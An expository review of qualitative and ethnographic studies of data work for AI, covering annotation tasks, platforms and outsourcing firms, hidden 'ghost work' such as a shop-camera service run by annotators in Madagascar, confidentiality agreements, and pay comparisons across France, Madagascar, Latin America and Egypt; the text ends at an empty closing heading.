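# Labour conditions in data work for AI: what ethnographic and qualitative studies have found

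## What data work is and how it came to be studied

Data work is the paid labour of collecting, labelling, checking or correcting data for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some data workers do tasks from a website at home, while others work in the offices of outsourcing companies. Software that recognises pedestrians, transcribes speech or answers questions depends on both groups. Since about 2010 sociologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have interviewed these workers, read their instructions and watched them work, at first mostly in the United States and India and later in Latin America, Africa and Europe.

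### From a street photograph to a trained model

A company building a driving system wants software that finds pedestrians, so it needs thousands of photographs in which people have already marked the pedestrians. One photograph, from a camera on a test car, might show a street with two parked cars and a woman stepping off the kerb. The company is the requester, meaning whoever orders the data and writes the instructions. In the instructions, it lists the categories to mark and tries to settle difficult cases in advance, such as whether a man pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If a car bonnet hides the woman's legs, the company also has to decide whether her outline should stop at the bonnet or continue down to where her feet must be.

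The photograph then appears on a worker's screen for annotation, which means attaching labels to data. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) describes the main methods and gives prices for them at the time, meaning what an AI company paid rather than what the worker earned. Sorting a whole image into a category cost one or two cents. Drawing a bounding box, a rectangle around an object, cost less than ten cents an image. A polygon follows the object's outline. The most exacting method, semantic segmentation, assigns every pixel to a category such as road, sky, car or person, and it cost a few dollars an image. Software often draws rough outlines around the cars first, and the worker corrects its mistakes.

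The work is then checked for quality, sometimes by giving the same photograph to several people and comparing the results. For boxes, a common measure divides the area that two rectangles share by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Two boxes 100 pixels wide and 200 high, offset horizontally by 10 pixels, score about 0.82. Work that falls below the requester's threshold goes back for correction. Who oversees this process depends on the type of firm. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found that managers did so at an outsourcing company in Argentina and that algorithms did so on three platforms in Venezuela.

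Annotators deliver a file with one line per box, giving four numbers for its position and size and the word "pedestrian". Engineers run the model on each photograph, measure the gap between the box it predicts and the annotator's box, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the gap. They repeat this many times across the whole collection, but hold back some annotated photographs to test the model on pictures it was not trained on. If it keeps missing people with umbrellas, the workers receive a new batch of photographs of people with umbrellas to annotate. Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024) therefore describe the process as a loop in which collection and annotation lead to a model, checks on the model expose its errors, and the errors create more data work.

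### The kinds of task

Drawing boxes is only one sort of data work. Tubaro and colleagues, drawing on research in France in 2017–2018, sorted the tasks by the point at which a person steps in. They distinguished preparation, verification and impersonation, and divided preparation into data generation and annotation.

Data generation produces new material. Workers on Foule Factory, a French platform, recorded themselves reading short sentences aloud, or thought up five ways to ask a virtual assistant about the weather. Annotation adds meaning to existing material, as with the street photograph. Another common example on the same platform was anonymising CVs. Workers removed names, birth dates and addresses and tagged where these had been, presumably so that recruitment software could learn how a CV is laid out.

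Verification begins once a product is in use. One interviewee spent six months listening to recordings, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, of people talking to a virtual assistant. She corrected mistakes in the assistant's automatic transcriptions, and engineers used her corrections to improve the system.

In AI impersonation, people secretly or partly do work that a product presents as automatic. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up selling an email assistant that scheduled meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had written the software. Later the program handled about 80 per cent of requests correctly, and human operators corrected the rest and approved every message before it went out. Tubaro and colleagues count that final approval as verification, so one person can do both impersonation and verification in the same shift. Their categories therefore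 describe what a task does for the product better than they describe separate jobs.

Data work also predates the chatbots that reached the public from late 2022. Their developers first train a language model on a huge body of text and then refine it with human help, a stage known as post-training. In some tasks, a worker reads a question and writes the answer the chatbot should give, which is a form of data generation. In others, the worker ranks two or more answers from the model. Developers use many thousands of these rankings to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Ranking falls somewhere between annotation and verification, because the worker judges a finished output but the judgement goes straight back into training. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a study of annotation workshops, states that across the field,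 annotation also underlies many post-training processes, though people associate it with older methods.

### Requesters, platforms and outsourcing companies

There is nearly always another business between the requester and the worker. A platform is a website that passes tasks to workers, treats them as self-employed and usually pays them by the task. An outsourcing company employs its workers, generally in an office with supervisors, and sells their output to requesters. The industry calls this business process outsourcing, or BPO. Miceli and Posada report that outsourcing companies charge considerably more per item than platforms. Many machine-learning firms choose them anyway because they expect better data and can talk to a manager when something goes wrong.

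The legal difference matters to workers. The terms and conditions of Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the best-known platform, classified all workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage under US law (Irani, 2025, *Turkopticon*). In the poorer countries to which technology companies usually outsource data work, some workers have jobs with companies, call centres or start-ups, but most find the work through international platforms such as Appen and Clickworker (*Data Work in Egypt*, 2026). Many firms fall between the two types.

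### What interviews and observation can show

To study how a group of people live or work, ethnographers spend long periods among them and record what they do as well as what they say about it. Their main technique is participant observation, in which the researcher watches the work, sometimes takes a turn at it, and keeps detailed notes. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics but sets it aside when the other person raises something unexpected.

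Studies of data work often combine interviews and observation with documents or questionnaires. Miceli and Posada read 210 sets of task instructions, observed the work, and held 55 interviews: 41 with workers, six with managers and eight with machine-learning practitioners who order data. This let them compare what requesters had written with how workers understood it.

A wage survey records what a task paid and how long it took, but it will usually miss what the worker thought the task was. In the French research, two people did the same task at the same price, circling the vegetables in photographs of salads. A teacher who did it in her spare time guessed that it was for a nutrition app, and she found the pay adequate for so little effort. An unemployed 25-year-old could make no sense of it: "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope."

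Interviews can also turn up work that a questionnaire misses. Tubaro and colleagues collected 908 questionnaires in 2018, and none of the answers mentioned content moderation, the reviewing of users' posts to enforce a site's rules. In an interview, however, one worker described checking terrorist videos for 30 hours a week, over several weeks, after the attacks of 2015–2016. The researchers analysed a question about only the person's most recent task on Foule Factory, while the interviews also included people on Appen, Clickworker and Lionbridge, so the difference may be due to the platforms as much as the method. One such account also cannot establish what share of data workers see violent material. Estimating that share requires a survey with a representative sample, which is hard to get in this industry.

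### How the research developed

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small tasks that computers did badly, and named it after an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a human player inside. Its most famous product is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that researchers used in 2012 to show what deep learning could do. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) recalls that ImageNet's creators hired more than 50,000 people through Mechanical Turk to label the images.

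Academic study of this workforce began around 2010, and a survey by Joel Ross and colleagues was among the earliest studies. One of the founding projects was Turkopticon, a browser add-on that Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created in 2009, when both were entering graduate school. It let workers review requesters and warn one another about bad pay, and at its peak 20,000 people used it each month. Irani says that her own academic writing rarely portrayed the workers and dealt mostly with the systems, and with the engineers and companies that profit from them. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, brought the subject to a wide readership. Its title is their name for human work that customers believe a machine is doing.

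Much of this early research relied on a single platform, Mechanical Turk. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a 2018 estimate that 75 per cent of the platform's workers lived in the United States and 16 per cent in India. That is a narrow base for general claims about data work, and the French project of 2017–2018 was partly an attempt to move beyond it.

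From 2020, researchers also went into outsourcing companies. Milagros Miceli and colleagues published research on Argentina that year, and Miceli's 2022 study with Julian Posada compared an Argentine company with the Venezuelan platforms. The French team's interviews had shown that many French technology companies bought data work in poorer French-speaking countries, so between 2020 and 2022 the team interviewed 180 workers in Madagascar and observed four data companies in the capital, Antananarivo. Over the same period, it gathered 2,428 questionnaires from workers in Spain and Latin America. Tubaro and colleagues say the differences in method rule out strict comparison between countries, so they consider the cases side by side instead.

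In the newest work, data workers increasingly do the research themselves. The best-known example is the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which they frame their own questions with academic support. Researchers have also begun to study the training of language models, though the public record on this still relies a good deal on journalism. For example, the Dutch research organisation SOMO draws on press reports for its account of GlobalLogic workers in the United States who were improving Google's Gemini models and lost their jobs in 2025 after complaining about pay and conditions.

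Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, and its *Closure FAQs* (2026) give 30 September as the date of permanent closure. Amazon offered no reason beyond an "assessment". An organiser told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years, with workers moving to competitors, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Krystal Kauffman, who relied on the platform for full-time work and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that most of the workers she encountered learned of the closure from one another. She insists that their labour is still in demand.

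Because of the closure, papers from 2012 or 2016 describe an open, anonymous and largely American marketplace that no longer exists. Their findings about the effects of payment by the task may well hold on Clickworker or Prolific, but only evidence from those platforms can establish that. Even platforms that began as marketplaces, such as Clickworker and Appen, now also hire, train and supervise groups of workers for particular projects, and these workers' conditions differ from those the early papers recorded. Nor can researchers return to the closed platform to check the early findings, and workers' own transaction histories stay online only until 28 January 2027. Data from its last years need extra care, because a Swiss study in 2023 estimated that up to 46 per cent of the platform's workers were using AI models to complete their tasks.

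### How many data workers there are

Official statistics seldom count online gig workers separately, let alone data workers. In the closest careful attempt, the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* estimates that between 154 and 435 million people do online gig work of any kind, from graphic design to image labelling. Data workers on platforms are an unknown fraction of that, and the estimate was not meant to cover employees of outsourcing companies. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for Germany's development ministry, refers to "millions" of workers behind AI systems, which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

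The two ends of the World Bank's range come from different methods. For the lower figure, its researchers added up registered accounts, estimating them from web traffic where a platform published no count, and divided by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker has an account. This undercounts workers in China, where web traffic is hard to measure from outside. For the higher figure, they surveyed 7,015 internet users in 17 countries in 2022, of whom 956 said they had done online gig work, and scaled up the results. When they checked this method against labour-force data from Vietnam and the Philippines, it gave more than four times as many gig workers once they included people who did the work only occasionally, so the top of the range is probably far too high.

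The number of registered accounts also overstates how many people are working. One earlier study estimated that 8.6 per cent of registered workers were active, while the World Bank's average across platforms is 37 per cent. Clickworker had 4.5 million registered workers by 2024, so at those rates it would have between about 390,000 and 1.7 million active workers.

Estimates of the workforce also depend on whom they include. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, points out that the World Bank's total combines freelancers with people doing small data tasks, and he thinks the share doing data tasks is growing. Counts can also miss office-based workers entirely. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found that people who annotate data and moderate content may have contracts that call them "customer service representatives".

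## From whom the work is hidden, and how

Data work is often called invisible by researchers and journalists, and different parts of it are hidden from different people. Users may not know that a product depends on people at all. Requesters on a platform know that people do the tasks, but they see only an interface and rarely learn who the workers are. The public and regulators may have heard of the industry but still be unable to name the firms in it. One reason is that some outsourcing companies describe what they do only as "call centre services", as members of the African Content Moderators Union explain in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. Workers see the task better than anyone, but many never learn who the client is or what the task is for.

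### Ghost work and the appearance of automation

Ghost work, in Gray and Suri's sense, depends on the customer mistaking a person's work for a machine's. Julie Desk, a scheduling assistant whose founders answered the emails by hand, fits this definition. Mechanical Turk fits it less well, because its customers, called requesters, knew they were hiring people. Amazon's chief executive pitched the platform as "human-as-a-service", according to the New Statesman. The people most likely to mistake the work for a machine's were those who used the products requesters built.

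Gray and Suri also explain why ghost work keeps coming back. They argue that each advance in AI creates a new, temporary market for people to fix the latest system's mistakes, a pattern they call "the paradox of automation's last mile". Once Julie Desk had working software, for example, it needed operators to correct the requests the software got wrong.

Irani argues that hiding workers helps a firm attract investment. Investors are much readier to back software, which can serve more customers at little extra cost, than a workforce that needs offices and a minimum wage. By keeping workers behind an interface, Mechanical Turk helped its customers look like technology companies when much of their work was managing labour. In *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, an essay about Turkopticon, Irani and Silberman write that Mechanical Turk "works by keeping worlds apart".

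If automation attracts money, some firms will presumably exaggerate how much they automate. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, cite a London investment firm that looked at 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence of AI in 40 per cent of them. They take this as a sign that hidden human labour is common. The figure doesn't really support that conclusion, since a start-up without AI may just be selling ordinary software.

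Firms sometimes reveal the labour, however. In *Lifting the curtain*, Newlands (2021) studied vendors of AI-as-a-service, which clients rent on demand, and found that they treat information about human effort as a commercial secret and disclose it when it suits them. She calls this strategic visibility. Vendors regularly conceal the people who prepare data, check results or impersonate the software, because the client never needs to meet them. But some products have to learn from the client's own data and staff before they work properly. The vendor then has to "lift the curtain" and admit that the system has mundane limits, while still selling it as advanced AI. A summary of her study from BI Norwegian Business School lists funding and the wish to avoid awkward questions about privacy and ethics among the motives for secrecy.

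### Shop cameras watched from Antananarivo

*The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) describes a French start-up, under the pseudonym AIView, that sells theft detection to shops. It is the hardest case to reconcile with a company's claims. AIView's software connects to a shop's existing cameras. Its website described an algorithm that detected "gestures associated with theft" in real time and sent staff an alert with a video link. On social media the company said it supplied almost 5,000 cameras to more than 100 shops in France, Australia, Belgium and the UK.

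In 2021 and early 2022 the researchers interviewed annotators in Madagascar who worked on the system. These workers received clips of six to eight seconds and had less than a minute to decide whether each one showed a theft. Their shifts covered nights and weekends. One said that the alerts were "real time videos". The researchers concluded that the annotators were watching a live stream, a few seconds behind events, and were in effect remote security guards. One annotator explained that if a child broke a bottle, the right label was "suspicious", and the supermarket's employees then got an alert and acted on it. This arrangement is AI impersonation as defined earlier.

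The software probably did some of the work. From the workers' descriptions, the researchers suspect that it detected human figures and left people to judge what the figures were doing, though nobody inspected the code. The annotators also labelled stored clips and checked one another's labels, so the start-up may have been collecting data to automate more of the job later. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* reports a webinar in which Casilli was blunter. He said of about 120 people working day and night in a shared house in Antananarivo that "they are the algorithm" and that they knew it.

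The annotators could see the shoppers ("families, old people, couples", in one worker's words), but a shopper who had heard only of smart cameras had no reason to ask who was watching from another continent. Newlands's vendors would rather avoid this sort of privacy question. The start-up, however, saw the annotators clearly. When one of them made a mistake, its operations officer held a video call, played clips of thefts and asked for the correct label. When workers noticed shoppers hiding goods in their clothes, an action that had no label, their managers told the client, which created one.

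The shops could see some of the labour, because AIView's technicians visited, observed how a shop operated and studied its recordings before the service began. One supermarket manager, who received an alert every thirty seconds on the ground floor, asked the start-up to stop sending alerts about shopping bags. The request would change the work of annotators in Antananarivo, but the manager made it to a software supplier. Le Ludec and colleagues conclude that claiming a service is automated hides data workers more effectively than any particular form of outsourcing does.

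Their article also covers a second start-up, which makes automatic checkouts for canteens, and draws on interviews with 26 data workers and eight start-up employees. An unnamed French start-up provided some of the money to pay interviewees. The workers' accounts are detailed and agree with one another, so there is little reason to doubt their descriptions of what they were doing. Two cases cannot show how many other "smart" products work this way.

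### How requesters picture the workers

Requesters on platforms seldom have any contact like AIView's video calls. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines whom requesters imagine doing the work, based on interviews with 52 people in the United States who had ordered data work for AI projects. The interviews, held between November 2022 and January 2023, lasted about 45 minutes, and each person also walked the interviewers through a task on a platform. Thirty-eight of the participants were ordering data for research and 14 for commercial products, and 46 had used Mechanical Turk.

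Most requesters had only a vague picture of the workers. They spoke of "the general public", and one called the workers "random" and another "strangers on the platform". One requester corresponded regularly with a few workers who received disability benefits and had come to imagine the rest as similar, but recognised that these were the people who wrote most often. The word "employee" came up once in the 52 interviews, when a requester was distinguishing the company's full-time annotators from people on a platform.

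Requesters became more curious about workers when the data disappointed them. They praised "good data", but none of them described a good worker. They blamed bad data on "bad actors" who cheated or clicked at random. A requester could therefore overlook a worker who did many tasks well, and start to think of them as a person only after a task seemed to be done badly.

Requesters knew so little about workers that they relied on indirect signs of who a worker was and how well they worked, which Rothschild and colleagues call proxies. Some of these signs were reasonable, but requesters did not agree on how to use them. One accepted workers with a past approval rating above 95 per cent, another wanted 98 and a third 99. One asked for 1,000 completed tasks and another for 50. Some took fast work as evidence of cheating, but a person who draws boxes around cars all day will be much quicker than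 a requester who has drawn a few for practice, so a minimum time can exclude the most experienced workers. Requesters also guessed when setting pay. Eleven estimated how long the task would take and paid their local minimum wage for that time, while another eleven picked an amount that felt appropriate or a random number.

These findings call for some caution. Graduate students did most of the interviewing as a course project and found many participants through their own and their teachers' networks, which helps explain why academics dominate the sample. The interviews also record what requesters said, which may differ from how they treat workers. Most of what they said concerns Mechanical Turk, which has since closed.

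### What workers do not know, and what they may not say

Workers, too, often know little about who their work is for. Williams and Miceli describe tasks in which people record their voices or upload selfies, family pictures and photographs of their homes without learning what kind of system will use the data. Subcontracting makes this worse. In the webinar, Casilli described an American company that passed the recruitment of data workers to a Chinese platform, which passed it to a Japanese one, which in turn used a Spanish platform to find people in France, who might know only the Spanish platform's name.

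Joan Kinyua, a former annotator who leads Kenya's Data Labellers Association, heard Casilli describe the shop cameras at the same event. She said she was sure she had worked on the project, because she too had labelled videos of people picking things up in a supermarket. She may be right, but the contractors that Le Ludec and colleagues list for AIView were in Madagascar and Indonesia, and several companies could have ordered similar videos. She had to work out her client from the contents of the clips, years later, which shows how little annotators may learn about whom they work for.

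Workers may have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to reveal what they know about the work or the client. One ordinary reason for these agreements is to keep competitors from learning about a product in development, and Tubaro and colleagues note that firms with confidential data tend to avoid open marketplaces for the same reason. Another is privacy, since the shoppers in AIView's videos would presumably want the annotators to be discreet about them.

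Confidentiality agreements in data work can restrict even what workers tell their therapists. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli and Dinika report that a worker who reviewed graphic material every day was seeing a psychotherapist, but her agreement prohibited her from explaining the specifics of her job. She told the therapist, "I work for a call centre." Some outsourcing companies describe themselves in nearly the same words. The therapist did not know what she looked at all day, and according to Miceli and Dinika the counselling did not work. A client can protect its product and its users' privacy without this restriction, since the therapist needed to know what sort of material she saw, not whose it was.

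*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, which a group of academics and the African Content Moderators Union produced during a project from August 2024 to March 2025, has the best available numbers on confidentiality. Of the 63 people who answered its questionnaire's question about problems at work, 42 listed strict confidentiality agreements and 52 listed fear of reprisal for speaking up. The union sent the questionnaire through its own network, and nearly all the respondents were content moderators, mostly in Kenya and mostly no longer working. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the proportions do not describe data workers in general. They do suggest that confidentiality agreements are only part of what keeps people quiet, since someone who expects to lose a job for talking may stay silent even about things that no agreement covers.

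### Objections to the word "invisible"

Calling data workers in Madagascar and Kenya invisible reflects a distant point of view, usually that of a customer or an academic in a rich country. Neighbours can hardly fail to notice a house in Antananarivo where 120 people work in shifts around the clock. Kinyua says that most Kenyan annotators live in one-room homes and may have to work with their children or spouse around. Governments also know about the industry. Kenya promotes outsourcing as a solution to youth unemployment. Madagascar gives digital-service companies tax exemptions in special zones, as Le Ludec and Cornet explain in The Conversation.

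The usual reference for this criticism is Raval's *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World* (2021). Casilli's *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it as a charge that the idea of invisible work comes from a Western-centred view, makes a complicated history of power look natural, and assumes a "public" that cannot see the work, without saying who belongs to that public. Introducing Raval's essay in *Tech Labor*, Avle and Fox draw from it the further question of whom all the talk of invisibility serves.

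Calling data work "invisible" can serve the observer. A researcher who reveals a hidden workforce gets a publication, and a requester who takes an interest in annotators may get better labels. Rothschild and colleagues argue that recognising workers' knowledge would improve datasets as well as the workers' treatment. But the word may do workers some harm. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, five of whose eight authors belong to the moderators' union, warns that calling people "invisible" or an "underclass" can undermine their own campaign for recognition as skilled workers. All five have university degrees and want others to acknowledge their competence, which a description of them as unseen victims leaves out.

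Casilli prefers the concept of "inconspicuous production", which refers to the unnoticed parts of any job. For a lawyer, arguing before a judge is conspicuous, while putting papers in a file is inconspicuous. The concept avoids dividing people into visible and invisible, and it draws attention to tasks that platforms don't take into account, such as training or searching for work. But it obscures the difference between work that goes unnoticed and work that people are required to conceal. The lawyer is free to mention the filing, whereas the worker in the therapist's office had a contractual duty to be vague.

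A better reply to Raval's criticism is to answer her question case by case. AIView's annotators were hidden from shoppers but well known to the start-up. The Nairobi moderators' families knew that the moderators had jobs, but the content of the work, and often the client's name, was secret. The claim that the work is hidden then no longer depends on a distant observer's ignorance, because it specifies who lacks which information and which contract, interface or sales pitch keeps it from them.

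The moderators' union takes much the same approach. It objects to the label, but it helped to map 17 companies with operations in 43 African countries. The mapping drew on members' knowledge because firms change their names and disguise what they do. The map shifts attention from the workers to their employers and clients. This helps people suing Meta over conditions at its subcontractors, since a claim against a client has to start by identifying it. The same study cites earlier research finding that conditions in outsourcing companies can improve when an outside party, particularly the client, demands it. In the case of the house in Antananarivo, AIView could change the contract, which a shopper shocked by the house could not do. Williams and Miceli likewise say that visibility "is certainly not enough" without better pay, enforceable standards and a way for workers to take part in decisions.

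## Platforms, outsourcing companies and the forms between them

Conditions in data work depend largely on the type of firm that passes on the work and the country where the worker lives. An annotator in Antananarivo typically works in an office, under a supervisor, for a monthly salary, while one in Caracas works at home, competes for each task and stops earning when the power fails. *Where does AI come from?*, by Tubaro and colleagues, is the fullest study of how firm and country combine, and compares fieldwork from Europe, Africa and Latin America.

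The term "embedded" comes from economic sociology. It describes a lasting, personal working relationship in which the two sides know each other, share information and solve problems together. The opposite is an arm's length deal, in which the buyer looks for the best price and owes the seller nothing afterwards. A requester who posts 10,000 photographs on an open marketplace is dealing at arm's length. A French start-up that makes canteen checkouts, described in *The problem with annotation*, had an embedded relationship with its contractor in Madagascar. When annotators could not identify a dish, their team leaders asked the start-up over a shared chat channel, and it revised its instructions. The start-up's chief executive said that he preferred "to keep a hand on almost-employees", which suggests that an embedded relationship can mean closer control as well as more help.

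### Working lives in France, Madagascar and Venezuela

For France, Tubaro and colleagues used the 908 questionnaires described earlier, all from one local platform, and 92 interviews with workers, technology companies and suppliers of data work, from 2018–2019. In Madagascar, in 2020–2022, they observed four companies, collected 294 questionnaires and interviewed 215 people, 180 of them workers. In the same years, they collected the 2,428 questionnaires from Spain and Latin America from users of two international platforms, and interviewed 58 of those users. They also interviewed managers of three companies in Cairo.

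The typical French worker did tasks at home around another job. Just over two-thirds had other work, and few did data work full time, because the pay was too low and irregular to live on. The extra income still mattered, as more than one in five workers lived below the poverty line, according to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a four-country study by largely the same team. Workers had almost no contact with clients or with one another. The local platform accepted only residents of France, and most of its clients were also French. Many of the tasks required knowledge of French language and culture, which makes such work hard to send abroad.

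In Madagascar few people can afford an internet connection good enough for platform work at home, so small and medium-sized companies supply the office, computer and connection, as they did earlier for call-centre work. Their employees were typically recent graduates who spoke good French, more often men than women, and they saw colleagues and managers every day. Contracts with overseas clients could run for several years, which made the work steadier than on a marketplace. Tubaro and colleagues describe the employment contracts as often short-term, whereas Le Ludec and Cornet, drawing on the same fieldwork in The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, describe the staff of formal companies as generally permanent. About half of the pay was a performance bonus, so even permanent employees' income could vary.

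French companies had considerable control over this industry. Le Ludec and Cornet report that of 48 businesses selling digital services from Madagascar's tax-free zones, 26 had French owners and nine had Malagasy ones. Clients also kept middle-management jobs for their own staff or gave them to more experienced contractors in North Africa. *Global Inequalities* calls the resulting relationship "quasi-employee", meaning that the French client directs the work closely but has none of an employer's duties under French law.

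Venezuelans worked directly for foreign clients through international platforms, which paid in dollars while Venezuela's currency was collapsing. The typical worker was a young man with a university degree, often in engineering or computing, and data work was his main income. Many started very early to match their clients' business hours. Old computers, slow connections and power cuts kept them out of the more demanding tasks. They solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, for about a dollar per thousand, or sold sets of selfies for face recognition. Those who sold selfies worried about where the pictures would end up.

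At the time of the interviews, one platform had also introduced a quota that limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in international data projects, because it wanted a more varied group of workers and regarded Venezuelan work as poor. Earlier research had found that nearly three-quarters of the workers on some platforms that supply AI companies were Venezuelan. If the same were true on this platform, each Venezuelan would have had about one twenty-seventh as many tasks as each worker from elsewhere. In practice, people who submitted slowly found that the tasks had run out. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the quality problems mostly to bad equipment and electricity, in which case the quota penalised people for their country's infrastructure. Some workers wrote scripts to get round the quota or disguised their location, at the risk of losing their accounts. The quota was temporary,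 and the researchers saw nothing like it in any other Latin American country.

The three cases differ in how close the workers are to the companies that use their data, and in how embedded the relationship is. Closeness here includes language, law and culture as well as geography.

| | Mostly arm's length | Mostly embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the requester** | France: home workers on a local platform | No main case |
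| **Far from the requester** | Venezuela: home workers on international platforms | Madagascar: office workers in local companies |

The table makes the cases look tidier than they were. The French platform began as a copy of Mechanical Turk but had moved towards managing projects for its clients, so it no longer fitted well in the top-left cell. Venezuelan workers had little contact with clients but a great deal with relatives, neighbours and online groups who did the same work. The empty cell matters for the later argument because it would hold workers who are close to the lead company in both senses.

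### Chains, managed platforms and living-room workshops

Requesters choose between these arrangements partly according to the task. A requester who needs thousands of different voices reading a sentence can get them through a marketplace, but one whose data are confidential, or whose product depends on people posing as software, needs discreet workers who will stay. Tubaro and colleagues accordingly found data generation and annotation in every setting, but in Madagascar they found verification only in formal companies. Some preparation work also went to such companies, including updating maps for military purposes, which requires access to sensitive data.

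In France, however, some verification was done without a conventional employer. One French worker checked whether an American company's voice assistant had understood its users. Between the worker and that company were the chain of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish firms mentioned earlier and an Italian contractor that managed the work day to day. Tubaro and colleagues call such arrangements "deep labour", by analogy with the many layers of a deep neural network. The intermediaries trained, monitored and supported the workers much as an employer would, but did not employ them. In *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?* (2021), Tubaro had already concluded that such subcontracting chains bring workers both tighter constraints and higher rewards than a simple marketplace does.

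Workers can enter some platforms only through another platform. Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) offers small tasks such as judging whether a search result is relevant. Workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. UHRS was the most widely used platform in *Data Work in Egypt*, where 385 respondents had worked on it. A count of Clickworker's users would include some of these people without showing that they were doing Microsoft's tasks. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* identifies Sigma AI and Toloka as firms that give labelling work to African workers without having a local office.

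The smallest intermediaries are workers themselves. In Madagascar, people with a good reputation on an international platform sometimes obtained more tasks than they could do and passed the rest to relatives and friends, who worked in a living room or a cybercafe. The work appears on the platform under one successful account, although several people do it without any contract. Formal companies also subcontracted to businesses in the grey economy when they were short of staff. Le Ludec and Cornet put these businesses at the bottom of the hierarchy, poorly treated and under pressure to deliver. A requester who chose a formal company to get a stable, trained workforce might therefore have received some of its labels from an informal one.

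### The same platforms in different countries

When the workers being compared are in offices in Madagascar and on platforms in Venezuela, it is hard to separate the effect of the type of firm from that of the country. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) held the type of firm constant by surveying platform workers in three countries, with 220 in Argentina and 214 in Venezuela in 2021–2022, and 477 in Brazil in 2023. The researchers posted nearly the same questionnaire as a paid task on the platform Microworkers, and in Argentina and Venezuela they also surveyed Clickworker users.

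| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Spend the earnings on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |

Average earnings were fairly close, but the money served different purposes. For Argentinians it was a way to get dollars. Their government restricted the purchase of foreign currency, and in 2022 a dollar fetched on average almost twice as many pesos on the parallel market as at the official rate. About half of the Argentinian respondents had a salaried or self-employed position elsewhere, and the most common use of the earnings was saving. Getting the full value of the dollars required virtual wallets, cryptocurrency and informal money changers, which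 favoured young men already familiar with digital finance.

Brazil had a steadier currency, so people with good jobs had less reason to do platform work. The work went more often to people who were unemployed, in informal jobs or on low pay, and particularly to women with children. In Venezuela, an average wage of $138 a month did not cover a household's basic food. Most respondents there had no salaried job alongside the platform, so work that could be a way to save in Buenos Aires could be a household's livelihood in Caracas.

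The comparison is better controlled than most in this field, though not perfect. The Spanish-language survey began during the pandemic, when restrictions on movement had pushed people towards online work, and the Brazilian one came afterwards. Nobody knows the full population of workers on a platform, so the percentages describe only those who took a survey task. Earnings also varied widely around the averages, and about a third of the Argentinians earned close to nothing.

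*Global Inequalities* adds France and Madagascar to Brazil and Venezuela, using data from 2018–2023. In Venezuela and Madagascar, the two poorest countries, well-educated young men did data work full time, while in Brazil and France it more often supplemented the income of people on the edge of the labour market. The study also finds that much of the work follows old colonial routes, such as the one from Madagascar to France, often through intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia. Newer routes run from Africa to the Gulf and China, and the Latin American comparison adds one from Venezuela to Russian captcha platforms. These publications come from one research group and reuse much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

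The Egyptian report, which involved two of the same researchers, adds 639 complete questionnaires from Microworkers and Clickworker users in 2024 and focus groups with 26 people, nearly all in 2025. Three-quarters of respondents depended on platforms to pay their bills. They earned an average of $58.76 a month, against a minimum wage of about $147, but spent only 12.3 hours a week on platforms. Their hourly earnings of $1.22 were slightly above the report's national average of $1.01, so the small monthly total owes a good deal to short hours. The report also says that hourly rates have been "frozen" since 2018, yet it compares the $1.22 with $4.43 from an earlier International Labour Organization survey, which is probably a worldwide average. The Latin American comparison uses the same survey's figure for Africa, $1.33, and by that measure Egyptian rates have hardly moved.

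Evidence from Egypt and Argentina suggests that companies and platforms recruit different people within the same country. In Egypt, men made up 76 per cent of the platform workers, but managers told Tubaro and colleagues that the data workers in some of the Cairo companies were mostly young unmarried women with degrees, who stayed for two or three years. In Argentina, platform workers often had degrees and other jobs, whereas the roughly 200 employees of the Buenos Aires company in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), by Milagros Miceli and colleagues, came mainly from slums and very poor neighbourhoods. Differences in satisfaction or career prospects between platform and company workers would therefore reflect their backgrounds as much as their employers.

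### Would an employment contract solve the problem?

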